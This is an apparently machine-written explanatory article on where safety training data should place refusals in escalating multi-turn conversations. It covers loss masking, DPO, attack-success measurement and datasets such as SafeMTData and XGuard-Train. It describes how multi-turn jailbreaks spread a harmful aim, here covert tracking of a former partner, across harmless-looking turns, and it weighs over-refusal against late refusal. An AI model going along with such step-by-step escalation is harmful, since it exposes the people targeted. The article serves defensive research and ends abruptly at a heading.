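# When a model should refuse or change course: training targets for escalating conversations

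## How an escalating conversation becomes training data

Developers build a chat assistant in two broad stages. They first train a language model to predict text in an enormous body of writing, then train it further on examples of how an assistant should behave. In some of those examples, a user asks for something harmful and the assistant declines. This training works fairly well when a single message contains the whole request, but less well on an *escalating conversation*, in which requests move step by step from harmless to harmful. No single message has to look alarming, and people exploit this when they try to get past a model's refusals, an attempt known as a *jailbreak*.

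Anyone who turns an escalating conversation into safety training data has to choose a *training target*, which is the assistant reply that training makes more likely at a chosen point in the conversation. The target can be a refusal as soon as a harmful purpose shows, a refusal only once the user asks for something harmful, or a recovery after the assistant has already given part of the help. The user's messages can be identical in all three cases.

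In *Speak Out of Turn* (2024), Zhou, Xiang and colleagues suggested adding multi-turn dialogue to safety training. They split harmful questions into milder ones and spread them over several turns. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated about 39% of the resulting dialogues with GPT-4 as harmful, compared with roughly 10% when one message contained all the sub-questions and none when the harmful question was asked directly. The paper attributed this partly to the scarcity of multi-turn dialogue in safety training. Others have since trained on such dialogue, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) lists supervised training, preference training and reinforcement learning among the resulting defences. But in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), three models still gave far more harmful answers when a simulated user spread an aim over several turns than when one message stated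 it in full.

### One conversation and its twin

Suppose a user asks an assistant how location sharing on a phone works, then asks in a second message how to tell whether it is on. In the third message, the user mentions a former partner who has cut off all contact, and wonders whether that person's phone might still be sharing its location. In the fourth, the user asks for a way to follow the former partner secretly. The assistant replies, and the user asks for more in the fifth message.

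Turn four is the *harmful turn*, whose request, read in context, plainly asks for harmful help. That label is hard to dispute. The first two turns are *latent-risk turns*, which look harmless but whose answers help the later request succeed. Two other markers are much more open to dispute.

The *intent turn* is the first user message from which a careful reader could infer a harmful purpose. Turn three is the natural candidate, but "could infer" is a loose standard, and the message may be innocent. The user may share a child or a phone contract with the former partner, or may want to switch off a setting that both of them forgot. An annotator who has read turn four will also find turn three more sinister than it looked at the time. One way to prevent this is to hide the later turns from the annotator. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, August 2026; one of three unrelated works of that year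 with the name) does roughly this by expanding each conversation into one example per user message, containing only the dialogue so far, and having a language model annotate each example. The annotator still has to guess what kind of person writes such a message.

The other disputed marker is the *harm-enabling turn*, the first turn at which answering would make the accumulated answers sufficient for harm. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, emphasise that this depends on the assistant's replies as well as the user's questions. If the assistant has kept to generalities, the harm-enabling turn in the phone example is probably turn four. An over-thorough reply at turn three could move it earlier, before the user has asked for anything plainly harmful, and a vague reply at turn four could delay it to turn five. So an annotator can't find the turn by reading only the user's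 messages. Annotators also have to decide what counts as sufficient, and for whom, because someone who used to share devices with the victim needs less help than a stranger does.

Suppose a second user sends the same first two messages but is afraid of being tracked. The third message mentions a former partner who keeps turning up wherever the user goes, the fourth asks how to stop the phone from revealing its location, and the fifth asks where to find help. Shen and colleagues also use a series of harmless-looking questions that could come from an innocent user or an attacker, and they built this ambiguity into their data, which includes 8,000 benign dialogues and 8,000 harmful ones. The benign dialogues share technical vocabulary with the harmful ones, so a monitor trained on the data can't rely on jargon to tell them apart.

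The twin matters for reasons beyond fairness. *HRGuard* (2026), a study of conversations about relationship manipulation, scores the attacker's and victim's sides separately. The main failure on the attacker's side is harmful assistance, while the desired outcome on the victim's side is protective support, such as helping the user recognise risk, set boundaries or seek help. By that standard, a curt non-answer to the frightened user is a failure even if it contains nothing dangerous.

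The twin also sets a hard limit on how early a training target can be useful. Through turn two, the model's input is identical for both users (apart from anything an operator knows about them from elsewhere), so no training on these dialogues can make the model treat them differently there. If half the copies of that shared opening are followed by refusals and half by helpful answers, the model that best fits the data refuses half the time, whichever user is asking. The two conversations first differ at turn three, and even there they share most of their conspicuous words.

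### Three sets of labels

The escalating conversation can go into a dataset in three ways. "Context" in the last column marks a reply that the model should read but not learn to produce.

| Turn | The user's message | Refuse at the intent turn | Refuse at the harmful turn | Recover after a partial answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How location sharing works | Answer | Answer | Answer (context) |
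| 2 | How to tell whether it is on | Answer | Answer | Answer (context) |
| 3 | Mentions a former partner who has cut contact | **Target: refuse** | Answer | Answer (context) |
| 4 | Asks to follow that person secretly | Not in the example | **Target: refuse** | Begins to help (context) |
| 5 | Asks for more | Not in the example | Not in the example | **Target: stop and refuse** |

A real user who is refused at turn three may well continue to turn four, perhaps with a better cover story. An example that ends at turn three leaves turn four blank, so it doesn't train the model to respond there. Training the model for that turn requires someone to write a continuation.

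"Refuse" at turn three can also mean several things. The assistant might decline to discuss location sharing any further, or it might explain how to check the user's own settings but decline to help locate someone who has broken off contact. Miah and colleagues label this middle course CAUTION. They score each conversation so far from 1 to 5. A 3 means the conversation is heading in a harmful direction and calls for a bounded CAUTION reply, while a 4 (a disguised request that demands harm) or a 5 (an overtly harmful request) calls for a refusal. Turn three of the phone example looks like a 3, and turn four like a 4 or 5. Many disagreements about when the assistant should step in are partly about whether a CAUTION reply counts as stepping in.

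In the last column, the assistant has already begun to give harmful help, which is called *partial compliance*. In the table, this happens in an earlier turn. It can also happen within a single reply that starts by helping with the secret tracking and then stops, which is called *course-correction*. A *recovery example* starts with harmful assistant text and continues with a refusal. Unlike the other two columns, this one requires deliberately including harmful assistant text in the dataset, so it is important that the model doesn't learn to write it.

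### Supervised fine-tuning and the loss mask

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next one. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given replies. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters, written $\theta$, so as to lower a quantity called the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

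Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives that token. The loss is small when the model gives the text a high probability. The factor $m_t$ is the *loss mask*, which is 1 for tokens the model is trained to produce and 0 for all others. Tokens with a mask of 0 stay in the conversation as context.

Trainers commonly mask the user's messages. In Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, an open-source training tool, computing loss on the assistant's messages alone requires turning on an option, according to the documentation. Practice varies more for earlier assistant replies. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) computes the loss on every assistant reply in a conversation. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a study of dialogue between personas, computes it only on the final turn and keeps the history as context. The *Mellum2 Technical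 Report* (2026) describes two variants of a model trained on the same data mix. One trains on all assistant turns, and the other, which reasons before answering, trains on only the last.

For ordinary chat data this may be a minor engineering choice. For escalating conversations it changes the lesson. Write $a_k$ for the assistant's reply at turn $k$, and $h_k$ for the conversation up to and including the user's message at that turn. Take the example that refuses at the harmful turn. With the loss on every reply, the model trains on

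$$-\log p_\theta(a_1 \mid h_1) - \log p_\theta(a_2 \mid h_2) - \log p_\theta(a_3 \mid h_3) - \log p_\theta(a_4 \mid h_4)$$

and with the loss on the final reply alone, it trains on

$$-\log p_\theta(a_4 \mid h_4).$$

Both contain the refusal, $a_4$, but only the first contains $a_3$, the helpful answer given just after the user has brought up the former partner. Someone who thinks turn four is the right place to refuse will want that term, since it trains the model to stay helpful until then. The term has the same effect if someone merely collected conversations in which the assistant happened to answer turn three, without deciding that it should.

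Reply length matters too. Suppose the three helpful replies are 200 tokens each and the refusal is 40, which are invented but plausible numbers. If the loss is computed on every reply, the refusal supplies 40 of the 640 trained tokens, about 6%, and the rest of the safety example trains the model to explain phone settings.

In the recovery example, $a_4$ is the partial harmful answer, so a loss on every reply would train the model to produce the text it is supposed to recover from. The mask should instead be 0 on that reply and 1 on the recovery at turn five. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* describes how to do this with a weight of 0 or 1 on each assistant message, although OpenAI is now winding down that fine-tuning platform. When a single reply contains both the harmful text and the refusal, one weight per message can't separate them, so the mask has to change partway through the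 reply.

In the intent-turn example, by contrast, training on the first two replies is useful, because the frightened user in the paired example should get the same replies. With a final-turn mask, these examples train the model only on refusals, so the helpful answers have to come from elsewhere in the dataset. The OpenAI guide warns that if 60% of the assistant replies in the data decline to answer when only 5% should in use, the model will likely refuse too often.

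Computing loss only on the final turn can still train a model on earlier replies, depending on how the developers split up the conversation. The Mellum2 variant that trains on the last turn also slides that target along the dialogue, which produces up to five training samples from one source conversation. If the conversation has five turns or fewer, every assistant reply becomes a target in one of the samples. Miah and colleagues also get a training example from every turn. They replace the original reply with a refusal wherever the label is DECLINE and leave it unaltered otherwise. You can't tell from the label alone what the model learns at a turn marked CAUTION, because the supervised target is still whatever the original assistant said while under attack, although a later reinforcement-learning stage penalises borderline content there.

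### Training on pairs of replies

SFT has no direct way to mark a reply as bad. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) does. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human ratings. It trains on pairs of replies so that the preferred one gains probability relative to the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

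Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it was before this stage. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is how many times as likely a reply is under the model in training as under the reference. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model near the reference, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset. In safety data, the preferred reply can be a refusal and the rejected one a harmful answer (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026, *Addition by Subtraction*).

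At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose training makes the refusal ten times more likely than under the reference model and the harmful answer ten times less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to about 0.49. But the loss depends only on the refusal's ratio divided by the harmful answer's ratio. A model that became half as likely to give the refusal and 200 times less likely to give the harmful answer would have the same loss. DPO therefore trains the model to make the refusal more likely relative to the harmful answer in this context, which is a bit weaker than training it to give the refusal.

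For an escalating conversation, $x$ is the whole history $h_k$. Earlier assistant replies are part of the prompt, so the loss doesn't train the model to produce them, much as with a final-turn mask. Preference pairs can also teach the model *not* to refuse yet, by making the helpful answer at turn three the preferred reply and a refusal the rejected one. SFT can only approach this target indirectly. Someone who favours refusing at the harmful turn would supply that pair, plus a pair at turn four with the refusal preferred. Someone who favours refusing at the intent turn would keep the second pair and reverse the first.

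### What the usual scores can measure

Researchers mostly evaluate these defences by *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of adversarial attempts that end in a harmful answer. For multi-turn attacks, *SoK* (2026) counts an attempt as successful if the score from a judge, typically another language model, reaches a set threshold within the allowed number of turns. The companion measure is *over-refusal*, in which a model refuses a request it should have answered.

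Attack success rate (ASR) doesn't measure when a model refuses. Suppose two models are each tested on 100 conversations like the phone conversation, and one refuses at turn three while the other refuses at turn four. If the second model's answer at turn three stays below the judge's threshold, no attempt succeeds against either model, and both have an ASR of 0%.

That hides problems on both sides. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the first model also refuses 30 of 100 frightened twins at turn three, because they too mention a former partner, and the second refuses 5. Both ASRs are still 0%. They would also be 0% if the second model's answer at turn three saved the user some work but gave too little help for the judge to flag. So a low ASR can't be an argument for refusing at turn three over turn four, or the reverse. A high ASR can count against a target that fails to stop the attack at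 all, or one that lets a harmful answer through on the way.

Reporting over-refusal alongside ASR catches refusals of the benign twins, but it can't settle the timing question alone either, because someone first has to decide which requests deserved an answer. Miah and colleagues argue that over-refusal is especially acute in multi-turn dialogue, since a model should remain helpful on benign turns even inside an adversarial conversation. Refusing at the attacker's third turn is therefore an error if that turn was benign and a success otherwise, so the score depends on the disputed choice of intent turn.

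ASRs are also hard to compare across papers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate usually counts attack *goals* achieved, and that the number of tries per goal varies between studies. A prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Judge errors can also distort the rate. In one of the paper's worked examples, two systems each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the expected ASRs are 60% and 46% because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems. A gap of that size between a paper on early refusal and a paper on late refusal could have nothing to do with when the model refuses.

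Measuring when a defence steps in requires labels on individual turns, because a single label for the whole conversation can't distinguish an early block from a late one. Shen and colleagues make this distinction by comparing the turn at which a defence steps in with the harm-enabling turn. *HRGuard* reports the average turn at which its safeguard first triggers, but counts only the conversations in which it triggers. A system that caught three attacks out of a hundred, all at turn one, would therefore have the earliest possible average despite missing the other 97.

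## The case for refusing only at the harmful turn

Under this target, the assistant answers the first three messages in the phone conversation and refuses the fourth, which asks for secret tracking. Part of the appeal is that a second annotator can check the label by looking at the same words. A refusal label at turn three would rest on a guess about the user, and such guesses can lean towards suspicion. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort ChatGPT prompts by intent, and noted that the model labelled as malicious some prompts that were arguably *dual-use*, meaning they had both legitimate and harmful uses.

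Refusing only at the harmful turn also avoids turning away users who would never reach it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people send the first three messages and 20 of them go on to turn four. Refusing at turn three would turn away 980 people who would never have asked for anything harmful. Waiting until turn four avoids this and still denies the other 20 a tracking method. The assistant can also give a reason the user can recognise, because the user has just made the harmful request. At turn three, it would have to accuse someone of a plan they haven't mentioned, or refuse without explaining why.

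Intent is also easy to hide. A user who learns that mentioning a former partner leads to a refusal can leave that person out next time, and the assistant then sees ordinary questions about a phone. The request for secret tracking is harder to leave out, since the user has to ask for it somehow. People do disguise such requests, but if they disguise one too well, they may not get the answer they want.

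### SafeMTData: a refusal at the first harmful reply

Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, built a dataset called SafeMTData around a target of this kind. They took 600 harmful instructions and had one language model write multi-turn attacks that approached each instruction through harmless-looking questions. They ran the attacks against a second model, deepseek-chat, and kept the conversations in which the attack succeeded. A judge model then looked for the first harmful reply in each conversation, and the researchers put a refusal written by deepseek-chat there.

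The refusal therefore goes at the first harmful reply, which may come before the last turn because the attacks are series of questions prepared in advance. That reply probably still comes late, since the conversations in SafeMTData average about five turns.

SafeMTData's rule puts the refusal at the first harmful reply, which may come before the first harmful request. If the assistant in the phone conversation keeps to generalities until turn four and then explains how to track someone, looking for the first harmful request would give the same result. But suppose the assistant volunteers a tracking method at turn three, when the user has only wondered whether the former partner's phone is still sharing its location. The rule would then put the refusal at turn three. The label is still easy to check, because the harmful answer is in the transcript, but the example trains the model to refuse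 a question that a more careful answer could have handled. Whether the data refuses a given question therefore depends partly on how badly deepseek-chat answered it, which weakens the claim that the assistant refuses nobody on suspicion.

The rule also depends on the judge. Ren and colleagues use GPT-4o to score replies from 1 to 5 and count an attack as successful only at 5. Their description of the dataset gives no separate threshold for placing the refusal. If that threshold is also 5, a reply that scored 4 stays in the conversation as an ordinary answer. For attacks on three models, the attack success rates based on GPT-4o's scores were within six percentage points of those from a majority vote of ten human annotations, although similar rates can hide disagreements about individual conversations.

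The finished dataset has 1,680 conversations, nearly three per instruction. In an appendix, the researchers mention collecting 1,000 successful dialogues, but they don't explain the difference. For fine-tuning, they mixed in two samples of ordinary chat for every safety sample.

### XGuard-Train: a new answer to the last query

Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, did something similar on a much larger scale. Their dataset, XGuard-Train, starts from 10,000 harmful behaviours in 13 risk categories. The X-Teaming system made two to five attack plans for each behaviour and carried them out against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. The finished dataset has 30,695 conversations, averaging 5.10 turns each.

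Where an attack succeeded, the last query had received a harmful answer, and a language model wrote a replacement. It received four things:

- the harmful behaviour that the attack was aiming for
- the conversation up to the last query
- the last query itself
- the unsafe answer

Its instructions were to explain why the last query was unsafe, refuse to give the harmful information, and make the reply fit the conversation. At turn four of the phone conversation, such a reply might explain that secretly following someone puts that person at risk, decline to describe how to do it, and refer back to the user's earlier questions about settings. A stock refusal would fit any harmful request, so training on one would do less to teach the model to connect the refusal with what came before.

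Keeping the unsafe answer also provides a preference pair for DPO, because the old and new answers respond to the same query after the same history.

Giving the writer the attacker's goal is more questionable. The model is trained only on the conversation, so if the last query looks innocent, the refusal may depend on a purpose the model cannot infer. The model could then learn to refuse innocent-looking queries late in a conversation. A simple check would be to ask a second annotator, who hasn't been told the goal, whether the refusal makes sense.

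The replacement procedure also changes only the answer to the last query. Earlier replies stay as GPT-4o, Gemini or DeepSeek gave them, and because they come from conversations that led to a successful attack, some may already have been too generous. Neither group mentions a loss mask in describing its fine-tuning, although both report details such as the learning rate and the number of epochs. If the loss covers every reply, the model is also trained on the overgenerous ones. If it covers only the last reply, the model would have to learn to answer harmless questions from the ordinary chat data. The claim that the model will still answer harmless lead-in questions therefore depends on a setting that the papers' descriptions don't specify.

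### Results against multi-turn attacks

Ren and colleagues tested SFT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Before training, their own attack, which later papers call ActorAttack, succeeded against 78% of the test goals. The rate was 34% after training with 500 safety samples and 32% with all 1,680, so more than tripling the safety data lowered it by only two points. Training also reduced accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 77.9% to 73.3% and on a coding test from 58.5% to 52.4%, while the score on a broad test of knowledge barely changed.

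A model can easily do well against an attack that was used to build its training data. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with SafeMTData, added two attacks that were not used to build SafeMTData. Each cell gives the ASR in per cent before and after SFT on SafeMTData.

| Model | ActorAttack | RedQueen | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.5 → 19.5 | 25 → 0.5 | 34 → 8 |
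| Qwen2.5-7B-Chat | 76 → 21 | 39.5 → 6 | 62 → 18 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 70 → 37.5 | 49.5 → 22 | 40 → 18 |

The fall on RedQueen and Crescendo suggests that the models learned something more general than how to spot ActorAttack. Part of the fall may come from the models simply refusing more, since over-refusal rose sharply on all three. The starting rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct against ActorAttack is 58.5% here and 78% in Ren and colleagues' test, so the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable.

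Rahman and colleagues trained models on about 14,000 of their conversations and compared the results with training on SafeMTData. Their Qwen-2.5-7B figures allow the fairest comparison, because they tested all three versions of that model under the same attack settings.

| Training data for Qwen-2.5-7B | ASR of X-Teaming | ASR of ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 79.2% | 21.4% |
| With SafeMTData | 77.4% | 8.8% |
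| With XGuard-Train | 40.9% | 18.2% |

Each dataset worked best against the attack that had produced it. SafeMTData did almost nothing against X-Teaming, and XGuard-Train helped only slightly against ActorAttack. Both datasets place the refusal at or near the point where the harmful answer appeared, so the timing of the refusal probably doesn't explain the gap. It seems more likely that a model learns to refuse at the end of the kinds of conversation it has seen in training. The difference in the datasets' sizes may also matter.

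The results for Llama-3.1-8B are harder to interpret. In the text, X-Teaming's ASR falls from 80.5% with ordinary data to 22.6% with XGuard-Train. The results table gives 52.2% instead of 22.6%, and according to a note, that figure comes from a stronger version of the attack, with more plans and more turns. The 80.5% has no such note. The 22.6% probably comes from the standard attack. If so, the improvement is large, but a more persistent attacker still succeeds about half the time.

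XGuard-Train had mixed effects on single-message attacks. On the Jailbreak Trigger benchmark, the rate of harmful answers rose from 10% to 18% for Llama and fell from 8.75% to 5.5% for Qwen.

This is decent evidence that training on refusals at the harmful turn can make a model harder to attack over several turns, but hardly any evidence that the harmful turn is the *best* place for them. Showing that would require training on the same conversations with the refusal at different turns, which none of these three papers does.

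### Judging the reply instead of the user

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI make a closely related argument, though they weren't considering when in a conversation to refuse. They object to training a model to refuse according to the intent that a prompt seems to show. Their example is two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3, which was trained this way, answered the neutrally worded prompt in full and refused the one that sounded a little more suspicious. It should have refused both if the details are dangerous and answered both if they aren't.

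Their alternative, *safe-completion* training, judges what the assistant writes. In an SFT stage, the model learns to choose between answering directly, giving only high-level guidance, and refusing with an explanation and some alternatives. In a reinforcement-learning stage, which rewards replies that the model generates itself, each reply earns

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $s$ runs from 0 for a severe violation of the content policy to 1 for none, and $h$ runs from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. Helpfulness includes useful alternatives and well-reasoned refusals.

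Three possible replies to turn four of the phone conversation, with invented scores, illustrate the reward. A reply that gives a working method for secret tracking might have $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0$, for a reward of 0. A bare "I can't help with that" might have $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that explains the harm and offers help with coping after a break-up might have $h = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.5. The reward is highest for the kind of refusal that XGuard-Train specifies. Refusals can be improved without changing when the model refuses, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) tries to do this by making the response explanatory and constructive.

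The product still allows some trade-off between the two scores, however. A reply with $h = 0.9$ and a borderline $s = 0.7$ would score 0.63, more than the fully compliant refusal. In a long conversation, several borderline replies could each score well unless the grader accounts for what earlier replies disclosed.

The policy behind the scores has the model refuse replies that provide what Yuan and colleagues call "meaningful facilitation", meaning that they would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but not practical guidance for a theft. This supports the harmful-turn position insofar as the model doesn't refuse on vague suspicion alone. But the policy also considers stated purpose, so if a user states a clear intent to cause harm, the model should refuse even high-level information that it would otherwise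 give. If the user in the phone conversation went back to the harmless first question after turn four, the assistant should presumably refuse that as well.

Yuan and colleagues graded four replies from each model to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, but they did not test escalation. In one pair of models, which differed only in safety training, safe-completion training made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Among safe replies, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. In the other pair, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but those two models differ in much besides safety training.

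On a further 620 prompts about biological risk, the controlled pair were equally safe, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy also compared replies to 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They rated the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

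These experiments grade individual replies to prompts, and the main text describes no multi-turn attack. Some of the ChatGPT prompts may have come from the middle of a conversation, but the main results don't separate them. The work is good evidence for judging replies when a single request is ambiguous, but it supports the harmful-turn position only by analogy when a conversation escalates over five turns.

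### When the useful answer has already gone out

A refusal at turn four doesn't take back the first three answers. In the phone conversation, the assistant doesn't know whether the former partner's phone is still sharing its location with the user. If it is, a helpful answer at turn three explains where to look, and the user can see the former partner on a map without ever sending turn four. A judge might well score every reply as harmless, and the evaluation would record a failed attack.

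Now suppose the sharing is off. The first three answers have told the user how an ordinary setting works and that it won't help. Only the answer to turn four would make secret tracking possible, so the assistant is still in time when it refuses there.

Defenders of refusing only at the harmful turn usually reply that single harmless facts are often freely available. Phone makers publish help pages about location sharing, so if a model withheld the first two answers, a stalker could find them with one web search. Withholding them would also fail the frightened user from the paired example, who needs the same answers and may need them more urgently. For those two turns, the argument is sound for both users.

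The case for refusing only at the harmful turn is weaker at turn three, where the assistant applies the general fact to a particular person who has cut off contact. It is weaker still when the hard part of a harmful project is putting the facts together. Each fact may be public, but which facts to use, in what order, and how to fix what goes wrong may not be, and an assistant can supply all of that over several turns. Yuan and colleagues' own policy counts procedural guidance and troubleshooting as possible forms of facilitation. They also observe that most high-risk biology queries are dual-use, so in that field a defender can't assume that a plainly harmful request will come before the assistant has given useful help.

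One way to keep the position is to hold the answer at turn three to the same standard as any other output. The assistant could explain how people can check and switch off location sharing on their own phones, without helping this user find the former partner. That would solve most of the problem in the phone example, but the training data would have to include such answers. SafeMTData and XGuard-Train are poorly suited to teaching them because both are built from attacks that ended in a reply with the judge's highest harm score. They therefore leave out conversations in which every answer scores low but the answers together give the user enough to do harm.

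## The case for stepping in before the harmful turn

The main reason to step in earlier is that some answers are harmful only in combination. Suppose a harmful project takes five pieces of knowledge and the user asks for one per turn. If the assistant answers four times and refuses the fifth, the user has only one piece left to find, perhaps from a search engine or another chatbot. An assistant that detected the harmful direction at turn three could have withheld three pieces instead of one.

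Earlier answers can also make the late refusal less likely. In *MUSE*, Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) put harmful questions to several models directly, then asked them again at the end of conversations that a search program had steered towards those questions. The rate of harmful answers rose from 3% to 36% for Llama-3-8B and from 4.5% to 78.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. The context clearly matters, although some of the rise reflects the program's many attempts at each question.

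If the conversation merely makes the model less likely to refuse, a developer can train it to refuse more reliably at the harmful turn. Stepping in earlier is strictly necessary only when the user already has the useful parts by that turn, because even a perfect refusal would then come too late.

### What stepping in can mean

At turn three of the phone conversation, when the former partner first comes up, the assistant has several options besides answering in full:

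- It can ask a question, such as whether the two of them still share a phone contract.
- It can give a narrower answer, explaining how to check and switch off what the user's own phone shares.
- It can redirect the conversation to the break-up and the lost contact.
- It can refuse to discuss location sharing any further.

A clarifying question delays an innocent user by one message, while a refusal denies them the whole answer. The case for stepping in early is therefore most plausible when the evidence at turn three is weak and the assistant's response barely inconveniences the user. An attacker can lie in reply to a question, but a narrower answer avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the user's honesty.

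### Safer replies at intermediate turns

Yan and colleagues also use their search program to build training data, in a method called MUSE-D. The program plays out many versions of a conversation with the target model. After each exchange it puts the original harmful question to the model, and the attack succeeds if the model gives a harmful answer. Many simulated conversations share an early exchange before they branch, so the program can calculate a risk ratio for that exchange:

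$$\text{risk} = \frac{Q}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of simulated conversations that passed through the exchange, and $Q$ is the number of those in which the attack succeeded. If 20 conversations share turn three of the phone example and 12 of them end with a method for secret tracking, the ratio is 0.6.

When the ratio exceeds a threshold, the model writes a safer version of its reply at that turn. The two versions become a DPO preference pair that favors the safer one. Further pairs come from the ends of successful attacks, so MUSE-D trains the model to refuse late in an attack as well as to be cautious early. The paper gives the threshold as 5, which no ratio between 0 and 1 can exceed, so it is unclear how risky a turn had to be to prompt a rewrite. The number may belong to the judge's ten-point scale.

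Yan and colleagues compared MUSE-D with standard DPO. Each cell gives the ASR in per cent for the original model, standard DPO and MUSE-D.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 11 / 1 / 0 | 39 / 20 / 16.5 |
| ActorAttack | 14 / 4 / 1 | 57 / 38.5 / 14.5 |
| The search program's own attack | 36 / 3.5 / 1.5 | 78.5 / 54.5 / 47.5 |

MUSE-D does best in every comparison, but standard DPO had already removed most of the risk on Llama. All the rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 test questions, so 3.5% against 1.5% would be seven successful attacks against three. The result for ActorAttack on Qwen is much more impressive. However, the paper doesn't report how many training pairs each version used, so MUSE-D may have benefited from more data. It also doesn't test for over-refusal, the obvious side effect to check for when a method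 makes intermediate replies more cautious. Scores on a general test of multi-turn conversation fell slightly on all three models tested.

*ShallowDefend* reports a less favourable rerun of MUSE-D. On Llama-3.1-8B, MUSE-D produced safe final replies in 67.2% of cases on average across five tests, slightly below DPO's 69.4%. On Qwen3-8B, the default data, in which only 32% of the preferred replies were refusals, barely changed the model. When the researchers switched to a version with 89% refusals, MUSE-D reached 85.7%, against 80.2% for DPO, but over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts, also rose from 7.2% to 20.4%. Outright refusals may have produced most of the safety gain on that model and the milder rewrites very little, although the researchers didn't set out to test this.

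### One label for the whole conversation

*ShallowDefend* has the model assess what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm before every reply. The model then writes COMPLY or REFUSE and replies in line with that decision. Since the decision is a single word in a fixed place, a program can check it without a judge.

The researchers expanded each conversation from a seed request. The correct decision is REFUSE if the seed is harmful and COMPLY if it is benign. The *self-verified* reward is 1 if the model's decision at the last turn is correct and a reply follows it, and 0 otherwise. Without the requirement for a reply, the model could earn the reward by writing only REFUSE.

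The alternative is an *external* reward, in which a classifier judges the last reply itself. The reply must avoid giving harmful help in a harmful conversation and must help in a benign one. This version adds a third decision, SAFE-REDIRECT. The self-verified reward can't use it because refusing and redirecting would both be acceptable in a harmful conversation, and the program needs one correct answer.

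Although the label covers the whole conversation, both rewards depend only on the final turn, and training adjusts only the text the model wrote there. If the phone conversation ends at turn four, the model still writes decisions at turns one to three, but choosing COMPLY or REFUSE at those turns has no effect on the reward. The method is therefore closer to refusing at the harmful turn than you might expect from a model that decides at every turn. Any early caution would be a side effect of the same model making decisions throughout.

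The researchers tried spreading the final reward over all the turns. Safety fell, and over-refusal dropped to its lowest level in the study. They think the spread-out reward pushed the model towards complying indiscriminately. This seems plausible, because a model that answers three harmless questions and refuses the fourth would get credit for three COMPLY decisions and one REFUSE. The result is evidence against spreading one reward over all the turns, but giving turn three its own label could still help.

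In other ablations, the researchers changed one component and retrained the model. Removing the written decision did the most damage. Safety fell on every test, and against attacks written by people it fell below that of the original model, even though the model still wrote an assessment. Removing the assessment did much less harm and mainly increased over-refusal. In a separate test on 104 harmful final turns, the researchers forced the word REFUSE into the output of a model that had the format but no safety training of this kind, and all its replies were then safe. So a model can carry out a refusal once it has committed to one, and the difficult part is getting it to commit.

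The table compares the original models with the trained ones. XSB is a second test of over-refusal, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Safe replies, average of five tests | Safe replies, attacks written by people | XSTest over-refusal | XSB over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9 | 38.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Llama, self-verified reward | 90.4 | 58.5 | 20.4 | 54.4 |
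| Llama, external reward | 92.9 | 71.1 | 21.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1 | 22.3 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen, self-verified reward | 93.4 | 75.2 | 26.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen, external reward | 87.6 | 63.1 | 16.8 | 42.6 |

The safety gains are large. The researchers describe the loss of helpfulness as modest, but that is hard to reconcile with a model that refuses more than half of the XSB prompts. Since neither reward applies to the opening turns, these results can't show whether deciding earlier would have worked better.

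### A label for every point in the conversation

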